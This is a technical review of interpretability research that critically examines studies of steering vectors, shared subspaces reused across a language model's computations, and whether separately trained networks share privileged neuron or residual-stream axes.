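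The paper also doesn't measure the null space of J. It counts the directions in which activations vary noticeably across 200 prompts, and reports 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. If each prompt contributes one vector, as the paper's notation suggests, the activations can't vary in more than 199 directions. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95% of them would appear unused however the model worked.

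A direction in which activations don't vary can still affect the output. In the tiny network of Makelov and colleagues, the dormant value never varies but has the largest output weight of the three. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation match the null space of J.

The differences in the main test may be small because the test changed v only slightly. The random vector always has length one, while v keeps whatever length the subtraction gives it. If v has length 10, adding the random vector turns it by only about 6 degrees. Two groups of 100 independent texts with no real difference would also differ by about 0.11 on average by chance, ignoring the sign. The results are therefore consistent with no effect on the traits, but such a small change to v might have had no visible effect even if J had no null space.

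A further experiment added random vectors of the same length as v to v and measured how much this changed the model's raw scores for the next token. In Qwen, the change was 85% to 105% as large as the change caused by v itself, and in Llama it was 54% to 84% as large. Vectors in the null space would have caused almost no change.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead cite the finding that adding a random vector to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length, so the ratio of the two changes was below one. But replacing v also removes it, and the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times their length. Even if the scores responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, mainly because v had a larger effect than a random vector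 of the same length, which suggests that v's direction matters.

A random vector could change the next-token scores without changing the formality scores if it affects many tokens without favouring formal ones. Many vectors would then be equally good at making text formal but affect the model differently.

The comparison of extraction methods also needs better controls. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe vectors with a cosine of −0.54 as nearly opposite, but the angle between them is about 123 degrees. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing it would reduce the angle to 57 degrees. The vectors' lengths matter too, since a principal component usually has length one and an average difference may be much longer.

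Similar scores don't show that both vectors worked. If one raised the sentiment score by 0.09 standard deviations and the other lowered it by 0.09, they would differ by 0.18 and still count as equivalent. Each score should be compared with the score without steering, but the paper shows that only in a chart, and its tables compare steered conditions with each other. On prompts similar to those used to calculate v, Cohen's d between the scores for v and its altered version also reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variation in the classifier's scores, but Cohen's d already divides by that variation.

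Extraction methods can agree when activations have a simple structure. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied small transformers trained on artificial sequences. If an activation vector is the sum of a task part and a current-token part, averages, linear probes and principal components all recover the same task vectors, as long as the principal components are computed from activations with the same current token. In ordinary prompts, however, the direction of greatest variation may reflect topic or wording rather than formality. A fair comparison of two extracted vectors would give them the same length, confirm that each changes the trait relative to unsteered text, and then compare Jv across many prompts.

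## Reusing a representation without claiming unique coordinates

Several later computations can use the same subspace even when no experiment has determined the axes inside it. Ma and colleagues claim to have found such a subspace in each of two language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B. They call it a hidden API, after the interfaces that let many programs use the same piece of software.

### Choosing the question after the state has formed

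Two internal states can lead to the same answer now and different answers later. Suppose one prompt sets register A to 3 and register B to 5, while another sets A to 3 and B to 8. A model asked for A should answer 3 both times, but if it has to add B to A, it should answer 8 in the first case and 11 in the second. A probe trained only on the first question could treat the two states as identical.

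Ma and colleagues therefore compare states by how the model responds to a range of later questions.

1. The model reads a description of related objects, program registers or logical premises, and the researchers store its hidden vector h at one layer.
2. Only then do they choose an operation, such as looking up a value, inverting a relation or running the next step of a program.
3. They record the probabilities that the model gives to its possible responses.
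4. They return to the same h and repeat steps 2 and 3 with other operations. They call these alternative continuations forked futures.

The recorded probabilities form the state's signature. The distance between two signatures is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the operations. It is 0 when the probabilities match and ln 2, or about 0.69, when the two states have no possible responses in common.

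The operation comes after h, so the stored vector can't contain a hint about it. Some pairs of states in the data, like the registers above, have the same current answer but different signatures. Other pairs describe the same situation in different words. Each of the three task families has 16 operations for training and four held out for testing.

### Comparing four organisations by description length

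Next, Ma and colleagues trained encoders that compress h into a shorter list of numbers, called a code, and decoders that rebuild h from it. They compared four ways to organise the codes:

- **Shared:** one code serves every operation.
- **Local:** each kind of operation has its own code.
- **Mixture:** a gate chooses among several codes, depending on the operation.
- **Distributed:** 16 components hold the information together, with no central code.

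They chose between these by description length, the amount of information needed to transmit the model's responses. A response that the system predicted with probability p adds −ln p nats (units of information), which is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 at 0.1. The researchers split the data into 20 blocks and predicted each block using only what the system had learned from earlier ones, so systems that learn slowly have longer description lengths. The total also includes penalties for parameters, dimensions and gates. A shared code has an advantage when what it learns from one operation helps predict another.

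| Model | Shared | Local | Mixture | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.292 | 1.508 | 1.672 | 1.981 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.187 | 1.481 | 1.594 | 1.863 |

The shared code outperformed the local codes, the next best method, by 0.216 nats in Qwen (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.278) and by 0.294 nats in Llama (0.208 to 0.391). If the gain came entirely from better predictions, 0.216 nats would mean giving the model's responses about 24% more probability. When the researchers left a whole family of tasks out of training and tested on it, the shared code still led by 0.184 nats in Qwen and 0.271 in Llama.

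The shared code is more economical than the local codes, but about equally accurate. When h was rebuilt in Qwen, the average distance from the original signature was 0.341 with the shared code and 0.343 with local codes. Both distances are large. If they are in nats, 0.34 is the distance between being certain of an answer and giving it a probability of 30%. Both kinds of code therefore seem to lose a good deal of information about later responses.

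The comparison with local codes may also be uneven. Ma and colleagues report 64 dimensions for every code and about 98,000 parameters for both organisations in Qwen. But a single linear encoder from Qwen's 1,536 coordinates to 64 needs 98,304 parameters, and the local organisation has six encoders, which must either share weights or be much smaller than the shared encoder. The penalties are also unclear. At the stated 0.02 per dimension, a 64-dimensional code would add 1.28 nats, more than Llama's entire total of 1.187, so the researchers must have rescaled the penalties.

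### Transplanting the code and blocking its paths

A code can predict a model's responses even if the model doesn't use it, so Ma and colleagues also edited the model's activations. For example, the base prompt might say that A is left of B and B is left of C, while the donor prompt describes a different arrangement of D, E and F. After the donor's code replaces the base's, the model should answer questions about A, B and C according to the donor's arrangement. It should also keep unrelated facts from the base prompt and not mention D, E or F.

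The shared code scored 0.91 for producing the intended change, 0.88 for preserving unrelated facts and 0.85 for not copying the donor's details. Local codes scored 0.72, 0.75 and 0.66. The reported averages are 0.87 for the shared code and 0.70 for local codes. These averages are hard to interpret because an edit with no effect would score about 0 on the first measure and 1 on the other two, for an average of 0.67, so the first score is more informative than the average.

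To find out whether the model normally uses the code, Ma and colleagues blocked paths between the layers that write it and the layers that read it. They calculated

mediated fraction = (total effect − effect with the path blocked) / total effect

If an edit normally changes a score by 4 but changes it by only 1 after the researchers block a path, the path mediates 0.75 of the effect. The fractions mentioned earlier, 0.749 for the code and 0.150 for controls, are averages over 25 paths of each kind. The controls matched the real paths in layer distance, activation size and how strongly edits there generally affect the model. Blocking several readers of the code at once gave a fraction of 0.714, compared with 0.138 for controls. This is the most direct evidence of reuse because it involves more than one later computation.

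Another result is harder to reconcile with reuse. The researchers took codes from three kinds of operation, which they call map, compose and reduce, and tested each code on all three. Transplants between matching operations succeeded about 81% to 88% of the time, but most transplants between different operations succeeded 6% of the time or less. This difference rules out the explanation that the transplants work merely by disturbing the model in general. But if all three operations used the same code, we might expect a code from one to work at least partly for the others.

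### Why the axes remain open

Ma and colleagues decline to call the coordinates unique because rotating the subspace changes neither the responses nor the effects of the interventions. A linear encoder E and its decoder D can compensate for a rotation R, just as a transformer's weights can. Replacing E with RE and D with DRᵀ leaves the rebuilt vector DEh, and therefore the signature, unchanged. Transplants are also unaffected because they replace the whole code. The description length can't favour one set of axes either if its parameter term treats all directions alike. Under a Gaussian prior with equal variances, for example, that term depends on the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation preserves.

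| Measurement | Does it change when the axes turn within the subspace? |
|---|---|
| Signature of the rebuilt vector | No |
| Description length, with an even prior on the weights | No |
| Effect of transplanting the whole code | No |
| Fraction mediated by the whole code | No |
| Number of dimensions with a significant effect | Yes |

For the result in the last row, Ma and colleagues tested each of the code's 64 dimensions separately and found that seven had effects that survived correction for multiple tests. Without correction, 64 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about three false positives by chance. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values and sets a stricter limit for the smallest ones. Seven results pass if the seventh-smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × 7/64, or about 0.0055.

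Whether a dimension passes depends on the axes. Suppose a code has two dimensions, and increasing the first by one unit raises the model's score for "are" by 3, while increasing the second raises it by 4. The effect vector is (3, 4), so with a cutoff of 2, both dimensions count. Now choose new axes along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The effects become

3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5

3 × (−0.8) + 4 × 0.6 = 0

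The effect vector is now (5, 0), so only one dimension counts. Its length is still 5, and later layers do exactly what they did before. In 64 dimensions, an effect of 1 on every axis can become an effect of 8 on one axis and 0 on the others. "7 of 64" therefore describes the code in the axes the encoder happened to learn, and doesn't mean the model stores the information in seven places.

The number of independent directions that several operations use doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If two operations have effect vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8), they use the same direction. If they have (3, 4) and (4, −3), they use two directions, and no rotation can reduce this to one.

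The reported effect sizes also make it doubtful that only seven dimensions matter. The average effect was 1.981 and the largest was 2.904. If only seven dimensions had any effect, the average over all 64 would be at most 0.32. Either the reported average covers only some of the dimensions, or many others had large effects that were too variable to pass. Random directions had an average effect of only 0.083, but testing the axes would require random directions from inside the 64-dimensional subspace.

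Several later computations can reuse a plane that has no natural pair of axes. Suppose three computations choose a verb, a pronoun and a determiner, and each reads a different direction in the same plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. All three depend on the plane, so transplanting it changes all three, but no pair of perpendicular axes gives each computation a separate coordinate. A neuron, by contrast, has a definite axis because of its nonlinear function, even if only one later computation uses it.

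### Whether training could fix the encoder's axes

The encoder's training might still favour certain axes. Ma and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The shrinking multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it favours none of the axes. The rest of AdamW works like Adam, so it could favour the axes in which the encoder stores its code.

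Dropout could also matter. During training, it sets randomly chosen entries to zero, here with a probability of 10%, and normally scales up the others to compensate. If it acts on the code, it penalises storing an important number in only one place. Suppose the responses depend on one number s. Storing s in a single coordinate gives an expected squared error of about 0.11s² under dropout. Storing s/√2 in each of two coordinates that the decoder weights equally reduces this to about 0.06s², because dropout rarely removes both. Dropout would therefore tend to favour rotations that spread an effect over more coordinates. But if two numbers vary equally and matter equally, the total error is the same in every rotation, so dropout would not favour any particular axes.

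Even if training did fix the axes, they would belong to the encoder. The language model's weights stayed frozen, so a preference for certain axes that comes from AdamW or dropout in the encoder isn't evidence of how the language model organises its state. One could check this by training several encoders from different starting points and comparing where their important axes point in the residual stream. If the axes differ, counts that combine runs are also suspect, because dimension 12 in one run needn't match dimension 12 in another.

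### The comparison with J-space

Ma and colleagues also compared their code with J-space, a representation from Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). J-space consists of content that a model can put into words and that is widely available to its later computations. The idea comes from theories of the brain in which specialised processes communicate through a small shared state.

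J-space scored about 82 on transplantation in Qwen, and the recovered code scored about 80. Features from sparse autoencoders and similar models scored about 62, directions chosen for their immediate effect on the output about 54, and random subspaces about 41. Ma and colleagues conclude that the code and J-space are practically equivalent.

Ma and colleagues' statistical wording leaves it unclear whether they showed this. An ordinary test assumes no difference, so a non-significant result means only that no difference was detected. The test they cite, TOST (two one-sided tests), assumes a difference at least as large as a chosen margin, so only a significant result supports equivalence. They call the two representations "non-significantly different under the stated TOST criterion", which could mean that the representations passed the equivalence test or that an ordinary test found no significant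 difference.

The distinction matters even for transplantation scores as close as 80 and 82. If the equivalence margin is 5 points and the standard error is 1, the difference of 2 lies well inside the margin, which supports equivalence. If the standard error is 4, the true difference could easily exceed 5, so the data would support neither a difference nor equivalence. The paper's margin of 0.02 is for distances between signatures, so it doesn't apply to these scores.

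If the two sets of axes perform equally well, performance gives no reason to prefer either. They might span the same subspace, two subspaces that share the part that affects the responses, or two largely separate subspaces that can each control the responses. To tell these apart, one would have to measure the angles between the subspaces and test whether each still works after the other is removed. A claim that one set is special would need a test on which the other does worse, though equal scores don't show that both sets are arbitrary.

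### How reliable the result is

The work is a preprint, and its method misclassified two of 16 small transformers whose organisation the researchers knew. They had trained four for each organisation and applied the method without using that information. It classified one network with local codes as shared and another as a mixture. One false "shared" label among the 12 networks without a shared code is a rate of 8.3%, above the target of less than 5%. Twelve networks are too few to test that target, since a true rate of up to about 22% would be plausible even with no errors.

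This error is particularly relevant because local codes are also the runner-up in Qwen and Llama. In the test networks, the correct organisation beat the runner-up by an average of 0.183 nats. The margins in the language models are somewhat larger, at 0.216 and 0.294 nats, but not large enough to rule out the same error. Small transformers built to have one of four organisations are also probably easier to classify than a language model that may combine several.

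The supplement contains unfinished editorial notes, including an instruction to replace abbreviated file identifiers with complete ones and a reminder about a corrected subtraction. It also describes transplants between task families as near random, but its table gives them an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.88 within a family and 0.53 for random donors. These lapses are a good reason to wait for a replication before relying on the exact numbers, though they don't show that the measurements are wrong. The argument about rotations is algebra, so it holds even if the measurements are wrong.

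### Consistent coordinates rather than particular ones

In *Beyond Task Success*, reuse depended on consistent coordinates rather than particular ones. The researchers trained new readers for frozen image encoders on a few labelled examples, without indicating which change of coordinates applied to which input. The scores fell steadily as the number of different changes grew.

| Changes of coordinates | Reuse score |
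|---|---|
| None | 0.4096 |
| One, the same for every input | 0.4099 |
| Two, varying between inputs | 0.3449 |
| Four, varying between inputs | 0.2679 |
| Eight, varying between inputs | 0.1836 |
| A different one for each input | 0.0154 |

All three encoders the researchers trained showed the same order. When they revealed which change applied to each input and reversed it, the score returned to 0.4096 in every condition, so the changes had destroyed no information.

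Suppose an encoder represents plural as (1, 0) and singular as (0, 1). If we swap the coordinates for every input, a new reader learns the opposite rule. If we instead swap them for a random half of the inputs, (1, 0) sometimes means plural and sometimes singular, and no rule based on the vector alone can reliably separate the two. *Beyond Task Success* proves more generally that perfect reuse is possible exactly when no two inputs that need different answers can produce the same vector.

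A shared change of coordinates is harmless only if the readers can adapt to it. Any linear reader can adapt to a rotation, but it may not be able to adapt to a nonlinear change. Suppose a code holds two bits, and the task is to tell whether they differ. The best linear rule on the original bits gets one of the four cases wrong. If we replace the first bit with 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match, the change is reversible and a linear rule gets every case right. The readers in the experiment were also trained after the change of coordinates, whereas the later layers of a finished language model are already fixed.

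The paper also defines a grouping of inputs for a given set of future tasks, in which two inputs belong to the same group if every task requires the same answer for both. This is the coarsest grouping that supports all the tasks, and it is unique up to renaming the groups. Forked futures group a language model's states in much the same way. In both cases a new task can split a group, but the groups don't determine the coordinates. A network can mark the groups "singular" and "plural" with 0 and 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1), or with any other pair of distinct vectors.

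### Four subspaces for the same numbers

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model represents the result of a calculation in the same directions however it computes that result. Their main model, Gemma4-12B-it, processes text and images through the same residual stream. It had to add or subtract numbers up to 99, shown as text or as a picture of that text. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they used DAS to learn a 22-dimensional subspace just before the answer. When they replaced one problem's activations in this subspace with another's, the model wrote the other problem's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

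They then tested each subspace on the other combinations. For example, they swapped the subspace learned from written sums between two sums shown as images. Their recovery score works like the transfer index of Steele and colleagues. A score of 100% means the borrowed subspace does as well as the one learned for that combination, and 0% means it does no better than a random one. Recovery averaged 77.3% between addition and subtraction in the same format, but 53.2% between text and images for the same operation. Across both operations, it averaged 57.7% when subspaces learned from images were used on text, and 33.4% in the other direction.

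Since a swap depends only on the subspace, incomplete recovery means that the learned subspaces differ, but text and images may still share a subspace that works for both. Suppose numbers from text vary along the first of two coordinates, numbers from images vary along the second, and later layers use the sum of the two. Swapping the first coordinate works perfectly for text but has no effect for images. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71) works for both, because it adds half of the difference to each coordinate and so changes the sum by the full amount. Training DAS on text alone wouldn't favor this line over the first coordinate. Training one subspace on text and images together would better test whether a common one exists.

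Juan and colleagues next looked for a map between the subspaces. They measured how activations in one subspace change when the answer changes, say from 52 to 71, and fitted a rotation and a scale to predict the corresponding change in the other subspace. They then added the predicted change to activations from new problems.

| Transfer between text and images, same operation | Recovery |
|---|---|
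| Borrowed subspace, no map | 53.2% |
| Scale only | 0.6% |
| Fitted rotation | 71.8% |
| Fitted rotation and scale | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |

A rotation in 22 dimensions has 231 independent angles, so a good fit on the training problems would mean little. The high recovery on new problems is strong evidence that the subspaces have nearly the same internal geometry. The individual axes have little meaning on their own. The scale-only map copies each text coordinate into the image coordinate with the same number, and it fails almost completely, even though borrowing the whole subspace recovers more than half of the effect. DAS learned each set of axes separately, so coordinates with the same number needn't correspond. The fitted rotation therefore corrects both for the arbitrary axes and for any real difference between text and images.

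The output vocabulary provides a less arbitrary way to divide the subspaces. Nine dimensions of each subspace contain all of its overlap with the output-layer directions that distinguish the ten digits, and the other 13 contain none. The researchers combined the nine-dimensional part from a problem with an answer such as 52 with the 13-dimensional part from one with an answer such as 57. Gemma, which writes its answers one digit at a time, still wrote 5 first, but then favored the second problem's final digit, here 7, in 77.6% of cases. The two parts therefore have different functions, although the choice of axes within each part remains arbitrary.

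Finally, Juan and colleagues related the 13-dimensional parts of all four combinations to one common frame. Separate maps between every ordered pair need 12 rotations and 12 scales, or 948 adjustable numbers. The common frame needs only 237, because one combination can serve as the reference, leaving three rotations. It worked about as well, picking the right number from 20 candidates 74.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the separate maps and 5% for chance. Any of the four combinations could be the reference, and rotating the whole frame changes none of the predictions, so the shared frame has no unique axes.

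When the researchers made addition and subtraction use the same rotation within each format, accuracy fell to 18.1%. They interpret this as evidence that each combination of operation and format has its own frame. But accuracy could also fall if the two subspaces were identical and DAS had learned different axes for them. A fairer test would first express both subspaces in the same residual-stream directions and then check whether a further rotation is necessary.

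## Whether separately trained networks use the same coordinates

Researchers test whether two separately trained networks use the same coordinates by running the same inputs through both and checking how much they have to transform one network's activations to reproduce the other's.

### Three ways to match two networks

Let the rows of X and Y hold two networks' activation vectors for the same inputs, taken from corresponding layers of equal size. The aim is to find a matrix M that brings XM as close as possible to Y. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared three sets of rules for M:

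- **Permutation:** M can only reorder neurons, so it pairs each neuron with exactly one neuron in the other network.
- **Orthogonal Procrustes:** M can rotate or reflect the activations, which mixes neurons but keeps all distances and angles.
- **Linear regression:** M can be any matrix, so it can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

The score is the correlation between XM and Y.

Suppose network A has one neuron for "plural" (p) and one for "past tense" (t), where p and t are independent and have equal variance. If network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, a permutation matches them perfectly. If B's neurons are (p + t)/√2 and (p − t)/√2, a rotation matches them perfectly, but pairing each neuron in A with one in B gives a correlation of at most 0.71. If B's neurons are p and p + 0.1t, a linear map can convert one network's activations into the other's, but no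 rotation can, because B's neurons respond almost identically while A's respond independently.

A good linear match therefore means that the second network's activations can be computed from the first's. A good Procrustes match also means that both networks place the inputs at the same distances from one another. Only the permutation score measures how well individual neurons match. As in the rotation test for neurons and concepts, the control rotates one network's activations randomly and recomputes the score. If the score drops, the networks' original axes match better than randomly rotated ones.

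Axes can be privileged within a network and still differ from one training run to the next. Suppose a layer tracks whether a noun is singular or plural and whether it names a person or a thing. One network might have a neuron for each combination, such as plural people, while another has separate neurons for singular, plural, person and thing. ReLU prevents free rotation of the neurons in either network, and both networks contain the information needed to choose a verb. But if the four combinations are equally common, no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.58 with any neuron in the other.

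The right way to match two transformers depends on the component. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) fits one rotation for the whole residual stream, a reordering of the neurons in each MLP, and a matching of the attention heads in each layer. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) reorders the residual coordinates instead of rotating them, and notes that residual connections force the same reordering on every layer, which makes a good match harder to find. A poor one-to-one match in the residual stream may therefore mean only that the method didn't allow rotations.

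### Axes that matter but differ between runs

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that the axes of the image classifiers they studied mattered but did not match from one training run to the next.

They first took a small convolutional network that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and randomly rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinear function. They froze the rotated layer, retrained the later ones, and repeated this for each following layer in turn. The error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. If the choice of axes didn't matter, the later layers could have learned to undo the rotations.

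The experiment applied the rotations before the nonlinear function, so later layers couldn't undo them. It therefore shows that a trained layer depends on its own axes, but training might still have produced an equally good layer with different axes.

Brown and colleagues then trained pairs of ResNet20 networks from different random starts, with layers up to 32 times the usual width. The average correlation between matched neurons stayed nearly constant as the width increased and did not approach 1. Two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones, except when the networks were at their narrowest.

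Earlier work had suggested that wide networks do converge. When researchers reorder one network's neurons to match another's and average the two sets of weights, the averaged network makes few extra errors if the layers are wide. They call this linear mode connectivity. Brown and colleagues found that extra errors also fall with width without reordering, and when a trained network is averaged with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise in their weights, so averaging can succeed even when the neurons don't correspond.

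Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. Freezing just two blocks was enough to significantly increase the match between the two networks' neurons, both in a convolutional network with residual connections and in a vision transformer. Later blocks add to the vector that the first blocks produce, which may be why they use the same axes. Two models can therefore use the same coordinates because they share early weights, even if the task allows many others.

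### Partial agreement in image networks and brains

Kapoor and colleagues found more agreement between runs than one might expect from Brown and colleagues' results. They trained pairs of convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and compared the permutation score for the original neurons with the score after a random rotation. Each range runs from the worst-matched layer to the best.

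| Network | Original axes | One network rotated |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |

Rotation lowered the score in every layer of these networks, so separate runs share axes to some extent. On the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, the differences were smaller, and in one ResNet50 layer the rotated axes matched slightly better than the original ones. One rotated layer in the second column reached 0.739, so a permutation score of 0.7 does not by itself show strong agreement between neurons.

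Most of these results are compatible with Brown and colleagues' findings, because a match can be better than chance and still leave most of each neuron's behaviour unexplained. But the two studies disagree about training. Kapoor and colleagues report higher scores in trained networks than in untrained ones on every measure. They used different networks and images, and took only one location from each neuron's activation map, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

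To explain the shared axes, Kapoor and colleagues point out that ReLU never produces negative values. A rotation that keeps every non-negative vector non-negative can only reorder the coordinates. For example, rotating (1, 0) clockwise by 45 degrees makes its second coordinate negative. But a real layer needn't produce every non-negative vector. If all its activations lie within 10 degrees of (1, 1), rotating them by 30 degrees produces no negative values. The argument also rules out only rotations, and the two networks for singular and plural people and things differ by something other than a rotation. The argument therefore doesn't explain why separate runs should settle on similar neurons.

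Some of the agreement may extend to brains. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. It also reports that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later areas. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes.

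Kapoor and colleagues compared brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. Matching small regions of the scans across people almost one to one worked nearly as well as fitting a rotation. But each region averages over many neurons, and people's brains have similar anatomy, so this is weak evidence about single neurons.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the shared axes help a network do its task. The researchers trained 180 image classifiers with an extra objective that pulled one layer toward the axes of a reference network or away from them. For every layer, the networks pulled toward the reference were significantly more accurate, and the difference in accuracy was larger for deeper layers.

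However, this alignment score depends on what a layer represents as well as on its axes. A network can lower the score by rotating its neurons or by discarding useful information that the reference network has, and discarding that information would reduce accuracy whatever the axes. A more specific test would keep the Procrustes score fixed and change only the permutation score.

### Which part of a transformer to compare

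Kapoor and colleagues found no shared axes in vision transformers. They compared training runs of the standard ViT-B/16 model, using the vector for a special token that gathers information from the whole image. Randomly rotating one run's activations made no detectable difference to the permutation score in any layer, although Procrustes and linear maps matched the runs about equally well.

Kapoor and colleagues describe this as an absence of privileged axes, but the test only compares two runs. Each run could still have its own special axes, such as a few coordinates with very large values, as long as they differed between runs. They suggest that GELU leaves transformers more freedom to rotate than ReLU does, but this isn't true of the neurons in an MLP. A simpler explanation is that the special token's vector is part of the residual stream.

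Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make this reply on theoretical grounds in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's values into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual neurons in one network match individual neurons in the other, apart from scale. They prove that weak alignment at two successive layers, measured just before the nonlinear function, implies strong alignment of the neurons that the task uses.

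The proof for ReLU relies on where each neuron's output bends. Suppose two neurons in network A receive a and b, and two in network B receive the rotated values (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. A's outputs bend where a = 0 or b = 0, and B's bend where a = −b or a = b. The next set of weights can combine these outputs but can't move the bends. So if the task makes use of the bends, the following layers of the two networks can be linearly related only if the neurons in this layer match.

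Let d be the number of neurons in a layer, and m the smallest number the layer needs to do the task to a given standard. The share of matching neurons is then at least m/d. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task needs at least 600 of them, at least 60% must match. A second theorem shows that if the networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and no layer contains redundant neurons, then, with rare exceptions, they are also weakly aligned at the earlier layers.

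These theorems assume exact alignment, which real networks never have. The approximate version of the second theorem gives

share of matching axes ≥ 1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d)

where e is the mismatch at the last layer, θ is how closely two axes must agree to count as a match, and L is the product, over the layers in between, of how much each can magnify an error. With e = 0.1, θ = 0.9 and d = 1,000, the guarantee is 99.9% if L is 1. If each of five layers can triple an error, L is 243 and the formula gives about −58, which guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these factors for real networks, and they leave open whether trained networks are free enough of redundancy for the theorem to apply.

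For transformers, the theory predicts that MLP neurons match one to one, but that attention heads match only as wholes, because the coordinates inside a head can still rotate. It predicts that residual streams match linearly but not axis by axis. This would explain Kapoor and colleagues' negative result, but the main paper reports no new measurement of it. One could test the prediction about MLP neurons by repeating the permutation and rotation comparison on those neurons in the same vision transformers.

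Measurements suggest that few MLP neurons match closely across separately trained language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens of text to compare the neurons of GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They found that 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently activated on the same inputs across models. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, which would imply many more matches if the networks were closely aligned. The difference may arise because GPT-2 has many redundant neurons, because its runs aren't aligned closely enough for the theorem to apply, or because the standard for a universal neuron is stricter than the theory's.

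Kapoor and colleagues also compared Pythia-160m models trained from different seeds. Rotations matched the models' sentence representations almost as well as any linear map did, while permutations did worse. The paper reports no random-rotation control for these models, so the permutation score doesn't show whether they share any axes.

### Nine language models and a fitted rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes the most direct claim about residual streams. It argues that separately trained transformers compute the same function in residual coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The evidence comes from nine Pythia-70m models, each with 512 residual coordinates, and from several two-layer transformers with about 104,000 parameters that check whether brackets match.

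McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the first Pythia model and applied it to the others. An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector into a list of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction for each active feature. Explained variance measures the quality of the result:

explained variance = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt vectors / squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

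A perfect copy scores 1, returning the mean vector every time scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. McCann then used Procrustes to fit a rotation from each of the other models to the first, and applied the same SAE to the rotated activations. The ranges below cover different places in the residual stream.

| Pythia-70m, first model's SAE applied to other models | Before rotation | After rotation |
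|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activity between models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The recovery after rotation fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that rotations account for most of the difference between runs. But explained variance recovers much more fully than the activity of individual features. McCann attributes the remaining gap to a smaller, non-rotational difference between the models.

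High explained variance may also be too easy to achieve. In the bracket models, McCann gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in the noise, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 of the variance in another model's activations after rotation. An SAE that reconstructs noise this well doesn't need the right features to reconstruct activations. The fitted rotation might restore the score just by aligning the directions in which the two models' activations vary most, so the correlations of individual features are the better test.

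### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann also trained SAEs on the other models and compared their decoder directions with the first model's. Without any rotation, the cosine similarity between each direction and its closest match averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoder directions match across models while the encoders use a rotated coordinate frame, and that cosine similarity is a misleading measure of whether two models share features.

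If the activations differ by a random rotation, however, decoders that had learned the models' features should not match. A decoder direction has to match its feature's direction in the activations, so it should rotate with them. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√512, or 0.044. The SAEs have 4,096 features, so the best match by chance would have a cosine of about 0.16.

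The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoder directions moved little during training. If each direction turned by 16 degrees from a shared starting point, and the turns were unrelated, corresponding directions in two SAEs would have a cosine of about 0.92. The SAEs could then match closely without having learned any common features. McCann trained and tested the Pythia SAEs on 65,536 tokens, only 16 per feature, so small movements are plausible. The paper doesn't report whether the SAEs started from the same weights.

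Inactive features could add to the effect. A feature that never activates normally keeps its initial decoder direction, so with shared starting weights it would match perfectly. If inactive features were the whole explanation, about 90% of features would have to be inactive to produce an average of 0.92, and only those would match closely. But McCann reports that at least 99% of features in the middle layers have a match with a cosine above 0.5, so most of the active directions must also have stayed near a shared starting point. The paper doesn't report how many features were inactive or whether the comparison included them.

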